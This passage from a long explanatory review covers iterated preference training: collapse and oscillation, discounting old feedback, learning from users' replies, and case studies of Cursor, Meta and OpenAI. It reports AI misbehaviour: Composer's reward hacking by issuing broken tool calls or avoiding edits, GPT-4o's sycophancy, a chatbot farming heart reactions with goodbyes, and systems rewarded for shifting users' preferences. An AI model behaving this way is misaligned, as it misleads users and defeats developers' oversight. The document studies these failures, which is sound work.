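It also gives little support to the paper's advice to use less on-policy data to prevent collapse. If all the data is on-policy, δ is zero and the bound constrains nothing. With only two responses, λ makes no difference.

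On-policy data can speed up collapse when most possible responses are bad. Suppose response A beats response B 60% of the time, and a poor response C loses to A 98.7% of the time and to B 98% of the time. If opponents are drawn equally from all three, the gap between A's and B's average win rates is about 0.07. If the policy has stopped producing C, the gap rises to 0.1, because comparisons with C no longer lower it. Chen and colleagues proved that this happens whenever a few good responses are clearly better than many poor ones.

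*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about models that learn from their own filtered output. In its setup, a company selects some of a model's outputs for training, the public selects from the new model's outputs, and the cycle repeats. If both have the same favourites, everything else disappears exponentially fast. If the company's joint favourites are A and B and the public's are B and C, only B survives. The researchers suggest that some disagreement may be necessary to keep a model's outputs varied.

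When the two sides' favourites differ, no procedure of this kind can simultaneously keep the content that only one side favours, give both sides equal influence, and end in the same place from every starting model. The proof of this assumes that selected output eventually swamps the original data, so a steady supply of fresh human writing could change the outcome.

### Experiments on human ratings

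Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer's ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity to build 7,497 preference tables of four responses each. They kept the 118 tables that contained a cycle and the 4,924 that were strongly transitive, and dropped the rest. They started each policy with a 25% probability on each response and ran 3,000 rounds.

In the cyclic tables, the swings grew on average as α or βλ increased. One table oscillated with α = 0.9 and βλ = 0.4, and also with α = 0.45 and βλ = 8. The size of the swings varied widely, though, and settings that destabilised one table could leave another stable. In the strongly transitive tables, higher values of α or βλ brought the policy's entropy close to zero. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, and is zero when the policy always gives the same response.

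When the researchers varied λ separately, more on-policy data slightly raised the final entropy, contrary to the paper's main argument. This may be because four responses are too few to create the long tail of poor answers that makes on-policy data risky. In the DPO experiments, β and λ largely determined how strongly the policy swung, and α made little difference. A fixed reference model may therefore do less to prevent oscillation in DPO than the IPO results suggest.

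The cycles came from randomly choosing a rating criterion for each pair, not from disagreement between people. The method also treats the more verbose or complex response as preferred, which many readers would dispute. Even so, only 1.6% of the tables were cyclic. If real preferences resemble these tables, collapse is a far more common risk than oscillation.

The theory also simplifies training by treating each prompt separately, while a real update that changes one answer also changes others. Another difference is that a real model can produce a practically endless number of responses. If the developer knows nothing about the preferences, the settling condition for K responses becomes α + βλ(K − 1)/4 < 1. With α = 0.5 and λ = 1, β must be below 1 for three responses and below 0.002 for 1,001. This limit is far too restrictive to use directly, and real preferences are rarely as extreme as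 the condition allows for.

The calculations also assume that preferences are known perfectly and that each round finds the exact best policy for them. The researchers relaxed the first assumption by estimating each win rate from only five comparisons. The same patterns appeared, but the timing of collapse and the size of the swings varied between estimates, and DPO became erratic at high settings. Trainers' preferences also stayed fixed for all 3,000 rounds, whereas in practice they would change.

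### Anchoring and old data

The most direct remedy is to use the same reference model in every round. This limits how far the pushes can add up, but it also limits useful progress. With α = 0 and a balanced base model, the policy in the brief-answer example gives 60% brief answers after every round. Further rounds help only if the developer learns something new about what trainers want.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this trade-off on a small language model with 410 million parameters. A larger reward model played the part of the human trainers. In each of four rounds, the researchers collected preferences on 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model and then trained the policy on it. They compared three ways of starting the policy:

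- from the original model each time
- from the latest policy
- from a point in between, found by interpolating the parameters.

Starting from the original model was the most robust choice, though it left less room for improvement. Policies trained from the other starting points often failed to recover from mistakes they had picked up in early rounds. Wolf and colleagues warn that a policy that always continues from the last round may lose so much variety that later rounds have nothing to improve.

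The handling of old feedback mattered even more. Training each reward model on the data from all rounds clearly beat using only the latest data or a sample of the same size drawn from all rounds. The worst combination was that smaller sample with a policy that continued from the last round. By the fourth round, only a quarter of the pooled data comes from the latest policy, so pooling works somewhat like lowering λ. It also gives the reward model more examples, which probably explains part of the benefit. Training the reward model takes more compute every round, and old feedback can become a problem if trainers change.

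This experiment shows that anchoring and pooling help when the reward model makes mistakes, but it doesn't test them on conflicting trainers, because a single simulated trainer gave all the feedback. After four rounds, the policy still got some of its score by exploiting the reward model's errors, whichever options the researchers chose.

Developers who want to refresh the reference model can stabilize it by merging checkpoints from several rounds. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) proposes this because noisy preferences in one round distort the policy, which then becomes the next round's reference and carries the error forward. In the cycle with β = 12, averaging the probabilities from rounds 1 to 5 gives A 33%, B 35% and C 31%, which is more balanced than any single round. The developer could get exactly this mixture by choosing one of the five checkpoints at random for each response.

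*PrefPI* (2026) reports that repeated DPO training of a model that generates movement trajectories was unstable at first. Each round used the previous policy as its reference. Training became much more stable after the researchers limited the size of updates, capped how far training could push the model away from rejected examples, and kept a moving average of the parameters. They made these changes together, so the result doesn't show how much the averaging contributed.

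### Methods whose final policy converges

If only the average of the policies produced during training settles, the developer has to store or merge many checkpoints. Several methods for Nash learning, which seeks a policy that no rival beats on average, therefore aim for last-iterate convergence, where the final policy itself approaches the solution.

One technique is the look-ahead update, in which the developer makes a trial update, finds out how trainers would compare responses from the trial policy, and then applies that feedback to the original policy. In the three-group cycle with α = 1, λ = 1 and β = 5.2, when the policy is close to the balance, an ordinary update increases its distance from the balance by 12% a round. A look-ahead update reduces that distance by 10% a round, because the feedback on the trial policy shows that the preferred direction is already turning.

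*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) uses this idea and proves that the final policy converges when the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The distance to the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor with each update. Each update takes two rounds of calculation, and the proof covers policies that store a separate number for each response, which language models do not do. *RSPO* (2025) proves convergence for a broader family of penalties.

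A penalty pulls the solution towards the reference model, so the policy settles slightly away from the one that trainers' preferences alone would give. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, 2025) avoids this with a method that predicts the next gradient from the last two. Its convergence proof requires a solution that gives every possible response some probability. The three-group cycle meets this condition, but the condition fails if any response is so poor that the best policy would never give it.

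*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) moves the reference model in stages. The policy trains against a fixed reference, which moves only after the policy has nearly settled. In the same cycle, letting the policy settle fully before each move would shrink its distance from the balance by about 11% per stage. So a moving reference model doesn't have to cause oscillation, as long as it doesn't move too early. The paper's practical version also uses moving averages and performs about as well as the best existing methods.

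Most of these proofs treat the preferences as fixed and known. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that developers learn preferences only by paying for comparisons, and have to choose which ones to collect. A method that converges quickly when preferences are known may still need too much feedback when they have to be learned.

These methods also don't prevent collapse. If Nash learning without a penalty leads to a single response, a convergent method still reaches that response, but without oscillating.

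### Rewarding variety

The developer can counter collapse by adding an entropy bonus to the training objective. In the brief-answer example, with β = 4 and the latest policy as each round's reference, a bonus of 0.05 times the entropy makes the policy settle at 88% brief answers instead of approaching 100%. The final log-odds are the gap in win rates divided by the bonus's coefficient, here 0.1/0.05, or 2.

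The same bonus is much less effective where trainers agree more. If 90% prefer brief answers, the gap is 0.4 and the policy settles at giving brief answers 99.97% of the time. This is one reason a single bonus rarely suits every prompt. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that a fixed bonus isn't enough to prevent collapse.

Too large an entropy bonus can push the policy towards gibberish, because mathematically it pulls the policy towards a model that gives every possible response equal probability. A fixed reference model at least pulls it towards sensible answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes problems with both low and high entropy in training a search agent. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. High entropy makes an agent incoherent.

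Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, recommend monitoring entropy throughout training and adjusting the updates in response. They found that many standard algorithms naturally reduce entropy, and that the precision with which the computer stores numbers also affects it significantly. Their methods change how strongly training rewards each response, or how far an update can raise or lower its probability. Models trained this way kept producing varied responses, performed better and could still learn new tasks.

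That research concerns reasoning ability, where variety helps a model find better solutions. When trainers disagree, high entropy does not ensure that the model keeps the minority's answer, because entropy measures only how evenly the policy spreads its probability. A model can raise its entropy by phrasing the majority's answer in ten different ways and still never give the answer the minority wants. To protect that answer, the developer has to include it in the training target and check how often the model gives it.

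## Keeping up with trainers whose preferences change

When trainers' preferences change, old feedback becomes misleading. A model that discounts old feedback quickly can follow the change, but it also reacts to random runs of unusual choices. Discounting old feedback slowly prevents those reactions, but the model then keeps giving people what they used to want.

### How long to remember

An exponential average makes this trade-off easy to calculate. Count each choice of a brief answer as +1 and each choice of a long one as −1, and after every comparison compute

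new estimate = γ × old estimate + (1 − γ) × latest choice

This is the earlier rule for two trainers who take turns, with the memory factor γ equal to 1 − η. A higher γ therefore means smaller steps and a longer memory. Suppose all trainers have always chosen brief answers, so the estimate is +1, and then they all switch to long ones. After n more comparisons the estimate is 2γⁿ − 1. It changes sign when γⁿ falls below one half, which takes

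n = ln 2 / (−ln γ)

comparisons, or 69 for γ = 0.99 and 7 for γ = 0.9.

A shorter memory makes the estimate noisier, as larger steps do. While preferences are stable, the estimate's typical error is √((1 − γ)/(1 + γ)) times the error from a single choice. The table shows this error for trainers who choose brief answers 60% of the time, for whom the correct estimate is 0.2.

| γ | Comparisons until the sign changes after a full reversal | Typical error | Chance of getting the majority wrong |
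|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.22 | 19% |
| 0.95 | 14 | 0.16 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.07 | 0.2% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.02 | Almost none |

A switch from 60% to 40% support for brief answers takes as long, on average, as a switch from 100% to 0%. But if support falls from 90% to 40%, an average with γ = 0.99 takes about 160 comparisons to switch, because the old majority was much larger than the new one. The developer can also use a different γ for each feature, such as a lower one for slang, which gives it a shorter memory, and a higher one for accuracy.

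### Discounting old comparisons

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to DPO. The method multiplies each comparison's weight in training by γ^age, where age is the number of time steps since the trainer made the choice. If a step is a week and γ is 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 weeks and 93% of it in a year. The developer therefore has to store the date of every comparison.

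Son and colleagues divide the resulting error into two parts. Learning error comes from having too few comparisons, and grows when discounting leaves only recent ones with much weight. Tracking error comes from comparisons that trainers made when they wanted something else. To balance the two, their proof sets

γ = 1 − √(B / (d × T))

where T is the number of time steps, d is the number of weights in the reward model, and B is an upper limit on how far those weights move in total. One of their simulations had 8 weights that moved by about 3.1 over 100 steps, which gives a γ of 0.94. Four times as much movement would give about 0.87. Nobody knows B in advance for real trainers, but the exact choice may not matter much, because the simulation's final accuracy was similar for every γ from 0.5 to 0.9.

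The researchers also trained Llama 2 7B on preferences that shifted gradually from Americans' survey answers to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. With discounting, the model predicted more than 60% of current preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. The gap reached 20 points in tests where preferences had changed suddenly and recently, and most old labels were wrong. When preferences did not change, discounting did no harm. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference.

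The researchers created all of these changes themselves. For one dataset, they calculated γ from the date the preferences changed, which a developer would have to discover.

*Controllable AI* (2026) points out that penalizing a policy for moving away from a reference model limits how far it drifts but doesn't correct an out-of-date reward, so the penalty can't replace discounting older feedback. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) suggests showing the reward model examples of current preferences and having it infer the scores from them, which avoids retraining it every time preferences change.

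### Detecting a change before reacting

Discounting removes old data whether or not anything has changed. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2022) includes a method that checks for a change first. For each pair of options, the method keeps a window of recent comparisons and counts one option's wins in the older half and the newer half. If the counts differ by more than a threshold, it discards what it has learned and starts again.

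Suppose the window holds 100 comparisons and the threshold is 15 wins. If trainers choose brief answers 60% of the time throughout, a check gives a false alarm about 0.2% of the time. If support for brief answers falls from 80% to 20% halfway through the window, the method almost always detects the change. If it falls from 60% to 40%, the method detects the change only about 13% of the time. A window of 400 comparisons with a threshold of 30 raises that detection rate to about 83% with the same rate of false alarms, but the developer has to wait for 200 comparisons after the change.

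The method reserves some comparisons for checking every pair in turn, including pairs that seem settled. Otherwise it might never detect that people had started to like an option it no longer offers. Ten options make 45 pairs to check, but a thousand make almost 500,000, so a chatbot's developer would have to monitor a few features instead, such as length and tone. Restarting from scratch after an alarm would also take too many resources for a language model. Lowering γ for the feature that changed would take fewer.

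### Keeping earlier lessons

Discounting feedback by age can erase lessons that nobody has withdrawn. Suppose trainers taught a model two years ago not to invent references. It stopped, so they have had no reason to mention the problem since. With γ = 0.95 per week, their old feedback now has 0.5% of its original weight, and the model may start inventing references again.

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which means mixing old examples into each new batch. Replaying everything would undo the discounting of older feedback, so the developer should replay corrections of fact, safety rules and basic skills at full weight, and discount only matters of taste.

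New training can also weaken what a model learned earlier, even when the two don't conflict. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on one goal and then on another, without replaying data from the first. They measured how often training had moved the model towards the preferred answer, so the untrained model scores 50%.

| First goal, then second goal | Score on first goal before second stage | Score on first goal after second stage |
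|---|---|---|
| Helpful, then harmless (HH-RLHF) | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| Harmless, then helpful (HH-RLHF) | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| Coherent, then verbose (HelpSteer2) | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| Harmless, then helpful (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 95.6% | 95.9% |

How much the model forgot depended on the order in which it was trained on the two goals and on the strength of the first goal's training signal. In PKU-SafeRLHF, where the safety labels gave a very strong signal, later training on helpfulness even widened the model's preference for harmless answers. The two goals' parameter updates were almost at right angles in every case, so the forgetting looks more like a side effect of moving the parameters than a direct conflict between the goals.

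Replay doesn't always prevent forgetting. In *Thomson* (2026), imitating example answers quickly damaged a model's general abilities, even with general material replayed among the examples. DPO did much less damage. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning forgets less than imitation does, mainly because it trains on responses from the current model (on-policy data). So on-policy data can help preserve old abilities, whatever its effect on variety.

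### Learning from the user's next message

Most users never rate an answer, but their next message often reveals what was wrong with it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on these messages directly:

1. The model answers a prompt, and the user replies.
2. The same model reads the prompt again with the user's reply as a hint, and calculates how likely it would now be to write each word of its original answer.
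3. Training raises the probability of words that the hint made more likely and lowers the probability of words that it made less likely.

The training signal for each word, or piece of a word, is

advantage = ln(probability with the hint / probability without it)

Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, the model adds an explanation, and the user complains. If the hint cuts the probability of a word in the explanation from 40% to 10%, that word's advantage is ln 0.25, or −1.39, and training makes the model less likely to use it. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing. The method doesn't need ratings, a second answer for comparison, or a reward model.

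The researchers tested it on about 14,000 real conversations from WildFeedback, which were selected because users had reacted to the answers. They also tried the same number of randomly chosen conversations. The table gives the scores of Qwen3-8B, an open model.

| Test | Before | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
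| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

These gains are modest, but they came from users' conversations with older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Imitating those models' answers made the smaller Qwen3-4B much worse. The new method raised its score from 37.9 to 46.1 on general answers but lowered it from 9.0 to 7.8 on maths and coding. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) tried other ways of training on users' follow-up messages and found gains on an easier test but none on a harder one.

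Kleine Buening and colleagues then tested how quickly the method adapts to one person. Another language model played a user who liked concise, casual summaries for beginners. The trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. In a separate run, the simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 interactions, and the model quickly reversed what it had learned.

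In the last experiment, one model learned three preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each. It kept the earlier ones while learning the later ones. The researchers had chosen preferences that a single answer could satisfy all at once, so the model never had to give one up.

Repeated training of this kind can still do damage. *Denser ≠ Better* found that a model learning a series of tasks forgot much more with this method than with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) used a similar setup with well-meaning simulated users who praised the model's initial refusals, but the model still became less safe over successive rounds. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't separate well-meant feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

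### Users who disagree at the same time

All of these personalisation tests used simulated users whose preferences were compatible or came one after another, so they don't show what happens when several users give one model conflicting feedback at the same time. A method that adapts within 50 interactions might fit the model to whichever user wrote last. If opposing messages arrive in the same batch, their effects might cancel and leave the model unchanged.

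This appears to be untested in published work, although later work reduces the number of conflicts that reach the shared model. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits each message into separate points. A point that every valid answer must satisfy, such as a factual correction, changes the model's default behaviour. An optional refinement, such as using a kitchen analogy, trains a second component that decides when to revise the default answer. Points that are unclear, irrelevant or in conflict with the original task change nothing.

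In real conversations, Qwen3-8B put only 19% of points in the first group, 43% in the second and 38% in the third. Treating every follow-up message as a lesson for everyone would therefore apply many people's optional requests to all users. On MemoryBench, a test of learning from simulated feedback, this selective method raised the model's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while Kleine Buening and colleagues' method reached 49.6. But the simulated feedback was unusually clear. An AI judge found fully usable feedback in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones.

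The method discards cases where a message conflicts with its task, but not cases where two users make reasonable requests that conflict with each other. If one user always wants analogies and another never does, the second component still has to predict from the task which user it is serving.

Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, avoid that guess by giving the model a written list of hypotheses about the current user, each with a confidence from 1 to 5. Their system writes separate lists for several batches of conversations and then compares them, because updating a single list after every batch let recent observations overwrite older ones that were still valid. With summaries of the conversations added, the system beat training on the raw history in all nine combinations of model and task. Each user's preferences stay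 in that user's list, so users with opposing preferences don't compete over a shared default in these tests either.

### When preferences only seem to change

Before updating the shared model, the developer needs to know why the feedback changed. If the trainers have learned something new, the model should follow them, but the same change in the data can have four other causes.

As in the earlier example of weekday and weekend users, overall support for brief answers can fall because the mix of trainers has changed, even if nobody has changed their mind. The developer can check for this by following the same people over time, or by weighting each group to keep its share constant. The person using a single account can also change. Kolpaczki and colleagues give the example of a music service where a sudden change in taste means that another member of the household has taken over.

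People may tire of a joke they liked at first, or come to prefer a layout because they're used to it. Boredom may explain why Cobot's reward fell. A preference that depends on recent exposure should weaken after a break, so the developer can stop showing the feature to some users for a while and then ask them again. If they like it again, the model needs more variety, and training it to avoid the feature would only start a cycle.

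Feedback can mislead a developer when satisfied users comment less often than dissatisfied ones. Suppose 800 users want brief answers and 200 want long ones, and the model gives brief answers. If 2% of satisfied users comment and 20% of dissatisfied ones do, the developer hears from 16 people who want brief answers and 40 who want long ones, so support for long answers appears to be 71%. If the developer switches to long answers, 160 people complain and only 4 approve, so the developer switches back in the next update. The model would keep alternating between brief and long answers even though no user's preference has changed.

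This bias is hard to avoid when the feedback comes from users' follow-up messages. Kleine Buening and colleagues had to leave out about 6,000 conversations that ended after one answer, and some of those users probably left because they had what they needed. Asking a random sample of users, including those who never comment, for their opinion gives a fairer estimate.

An AI system can change the preferences of the people who train it. A chatbot that always gives brief answers may teach people to expect them, and one that flatters people may make honest criticism feel rude. Repeat tests and surveys would confirm the change, because the trainers now sincerely want something different. The developer has to decide whether preferences that the system helped to create should count as much as the old ones.

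### The incentive to change what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that a system can earn more reward by changing what its users want, even if nobody designed it to. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but this turns him into a believer, and he gives 100 points for each one after that. Over three steps, the system earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points by showing him conspiracy theories and 0 by showing him none, so the policy with the highest total reward is the one that makes Bob a believer.

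A system that considered only the next step would not try to influence Bob. But such a system would also have no reason to avoid clickbait, because a sensational headline earns a click now and reduces trust in the site only later. No single planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

Training on Bob's original preferences doesn't solve the problem either. If the developer first collects his feedback after he has become a believer, the system will try to keep him a believer, and he will endorse this each time the developer asks again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They compare eight rules for deciding which version of a person's preferences counts, and find a weakness in each.

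| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the system influenced them |
| The person at the start | Can lock in views they would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them improve beyond that |
| The person at each moment, with any influence forbidden | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
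| The person now, looking one step ahead | Still allows clickbait |
| One version chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version, each of which must prefer the system to none | Often allows only inaction |

They place standard RLHF close to the second rule, because annotators judge an answer after it may already have flattered or misled them. Discounting old comparisons gives recent preferences the most weight, and Son and colleagues acknowledge that this is a value judgment. If the system has been changing its trainers' preferences, discounting gives the most weight to the feedback it has influenced most.

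A developer can measure this influence by keeping a randomly chosen group on an older version of the model. Suppose support for brief answers rises from 50% to 65% among people who use the new version and from 50% to 52% among those kept on the older one. The new version accounts for about 13 of the 15 points. The comparison doesn't show whether the influence was harmful, since a good tutor also changes what students value. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formal rule will settle such cases, but they note that people often help one another in acceptable ways without one.

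## Testing, releasing and rolling back updates trained on users' feedback

Developers usually judge an update to a live product with an A/B test. They randomly give some users the new version and others the old one, and compare what the two groups do. If people like something that harms them, though, an A/B test will favour it. Cursor, Meta and OpenAI have described updates trained on users' reactions, including some that went wrong.

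### Cursor Tab

Cursor is a code editor whose Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and the next edit is sometimes impossible to predict, so Tab's model also has to learn when to show nothing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model on users' choices.

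In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when p, the chance that the user accepts it, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15, so the model maximizes its reward by showing the first and withholding the second. For a threshold of 40%, the rewards would be 0.6 for an accepted suggestion and −0.4 for a rejected one. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and on any further suggestions that follow it.

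Developers can add a separate filter instead of retraining the model. In 2022, GitHub Copilot hid suggestions when a small model with 11 inputs gave them a score below 15%. Cursor retrained its Tab model because Tab already represents the code in far more detail than such a filter does.

Cursor releases each new version to users before computing the next update, because training needs feedback on the latest version's suggestions (on-policy data). Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and saw far fewer unwanted ones. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, rejections fell from 70 to about 49 for every 100 suggestions the old model would have made.

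Developers choose what counts as a rejection. In an open re-creation of this loop, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* counts a suggestion as rejected if the user hasn't accepted it within ten seconds. A user who takes longer than that to read a suggestion before accepting it would therefore teach the model to make fewer suggestions.

### Composer

Composer is Cursor's model for longer tasks, in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours:

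1. Cursor collects billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from users' interactions with the current version and turns users' reactions into rewards.
2. It adjusts the model's parameters.
3. It runs the new version on a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant losses in quality.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The gains are small, but a process that runs several times a day can add to them.

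Composer also learned to raise its reward in ways that didn't help users, which researchers call reward hacking. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool request, such as a badly formed command, so Composer learned to make broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose success earned 1, failure earned −1, and a task had a 30% chance of success. Trying would earn −0.4 on average, while a broken request would earn nothing. Cursor fixed this by counting broken requests as bad outcomes.

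The second problem was harder to see. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but the reward gave it no reason to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through its monitoring and changed the reward until the share was stable.

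In both cases, Composer could avoid a bad score by not doing the task. Tab's reward is designed to allow this, because showing nothing is often the right choice when nobody has asked for a suggestion, but a Composer user has asked for something.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live users but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas people who need working code will complain. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) makes a similar case for a video recommender. In its A/B tests, training directly on users' behaviour raised watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for training on a reward model. But longer watch time doesn't show that people were glad they watched. Someone who gets flattering advice about their marriage may also never learn that it was bad, whereas programmers usually find out whether their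 code works.

### Meta's heart reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested the effects of training a chatbot for approval. Users of Meta's chatbot can add a heart to a reply, and do so for about 0.1% of replies. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight the hearts had.

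| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, mostly when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Reply length hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only length would have missed these changes.

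Han and colleagues also built a pre-release test that uses the heart-predicting model to score each candidate's answers to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, these scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. However, the developers hadn't trained any of those ten versions to earn hearts, and a score usually becomes less reliable once a model is trained to raise it. The heart model was also bad at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The researchers therefore recommend using it only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

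### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included more recent data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

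A small weight on users' ratings can be enough to make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose the honest answer scores 6 on the main signal and 4 on users' ratings, while the flattering one scores 5 and 8. With all the weight on the main signal, the honest answer scores higher. With 20% of the weight on users' ratings, both score 5.6, and with any more than that, the flattering answer scores higher.

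The update did well in tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. None of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who try each new model said the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

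A *New York Times* investigation is more critical of the company. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the update won its A/B tests because people came back more often, and managers approved it even though the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than testers' doubts.

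A rough calculation shows why those doubts deserved more weight. Suppose one update in ten has a hidden problem with its behaviour, and testers object to 60% of the bad updates and 10% of the good ones. An objection then raises the chance of a problem from 10% to 40%. A good A/B result doesn't reduce that chance if users enjoy the problem behaviour. If a bad update would do four times as much harm as a good one would do good, the developer needs to be at least 80% sure the update is good to justify releasing it, but after an objection the chance is only 60%.

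### Whether OpenAI's changes worked

After the rollback, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It said problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, to let some volunteers try certain models early, and to publish the known limitations of smaller updates.

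OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic by scoring its responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

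The fixed test probably measures something close to what the model was trained to reduce, so some improvement on it was to be expected. The live results are stronger evidence, but a method that misses subtle flattery would also miss it in live conversations. *GPT-5s Are Alive* warns that training against one visible form of misbehaviour may produce forms that are harder to notice.

Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* reports that OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier after its release because some users missed GPT-4o's warmth, and that the company said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. OpenAI also worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update, which reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). GPT-4o remained sycophantic even after OpenAI rolled back its worst version. It was still the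 company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when OpenAI retired it in February 2026, as Silberling (2026) reported in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*.

Independent tests suggest that sycophancy is common across the industry. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading models as of September 2026. Every model gave people more arguments for the choice they were already leaning towards than against it, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. However, according to Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Stanford study found that many known weaknesses of language models have faded but that sycophancy is one of three that have grown.

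### Manipulation aimed at a few users

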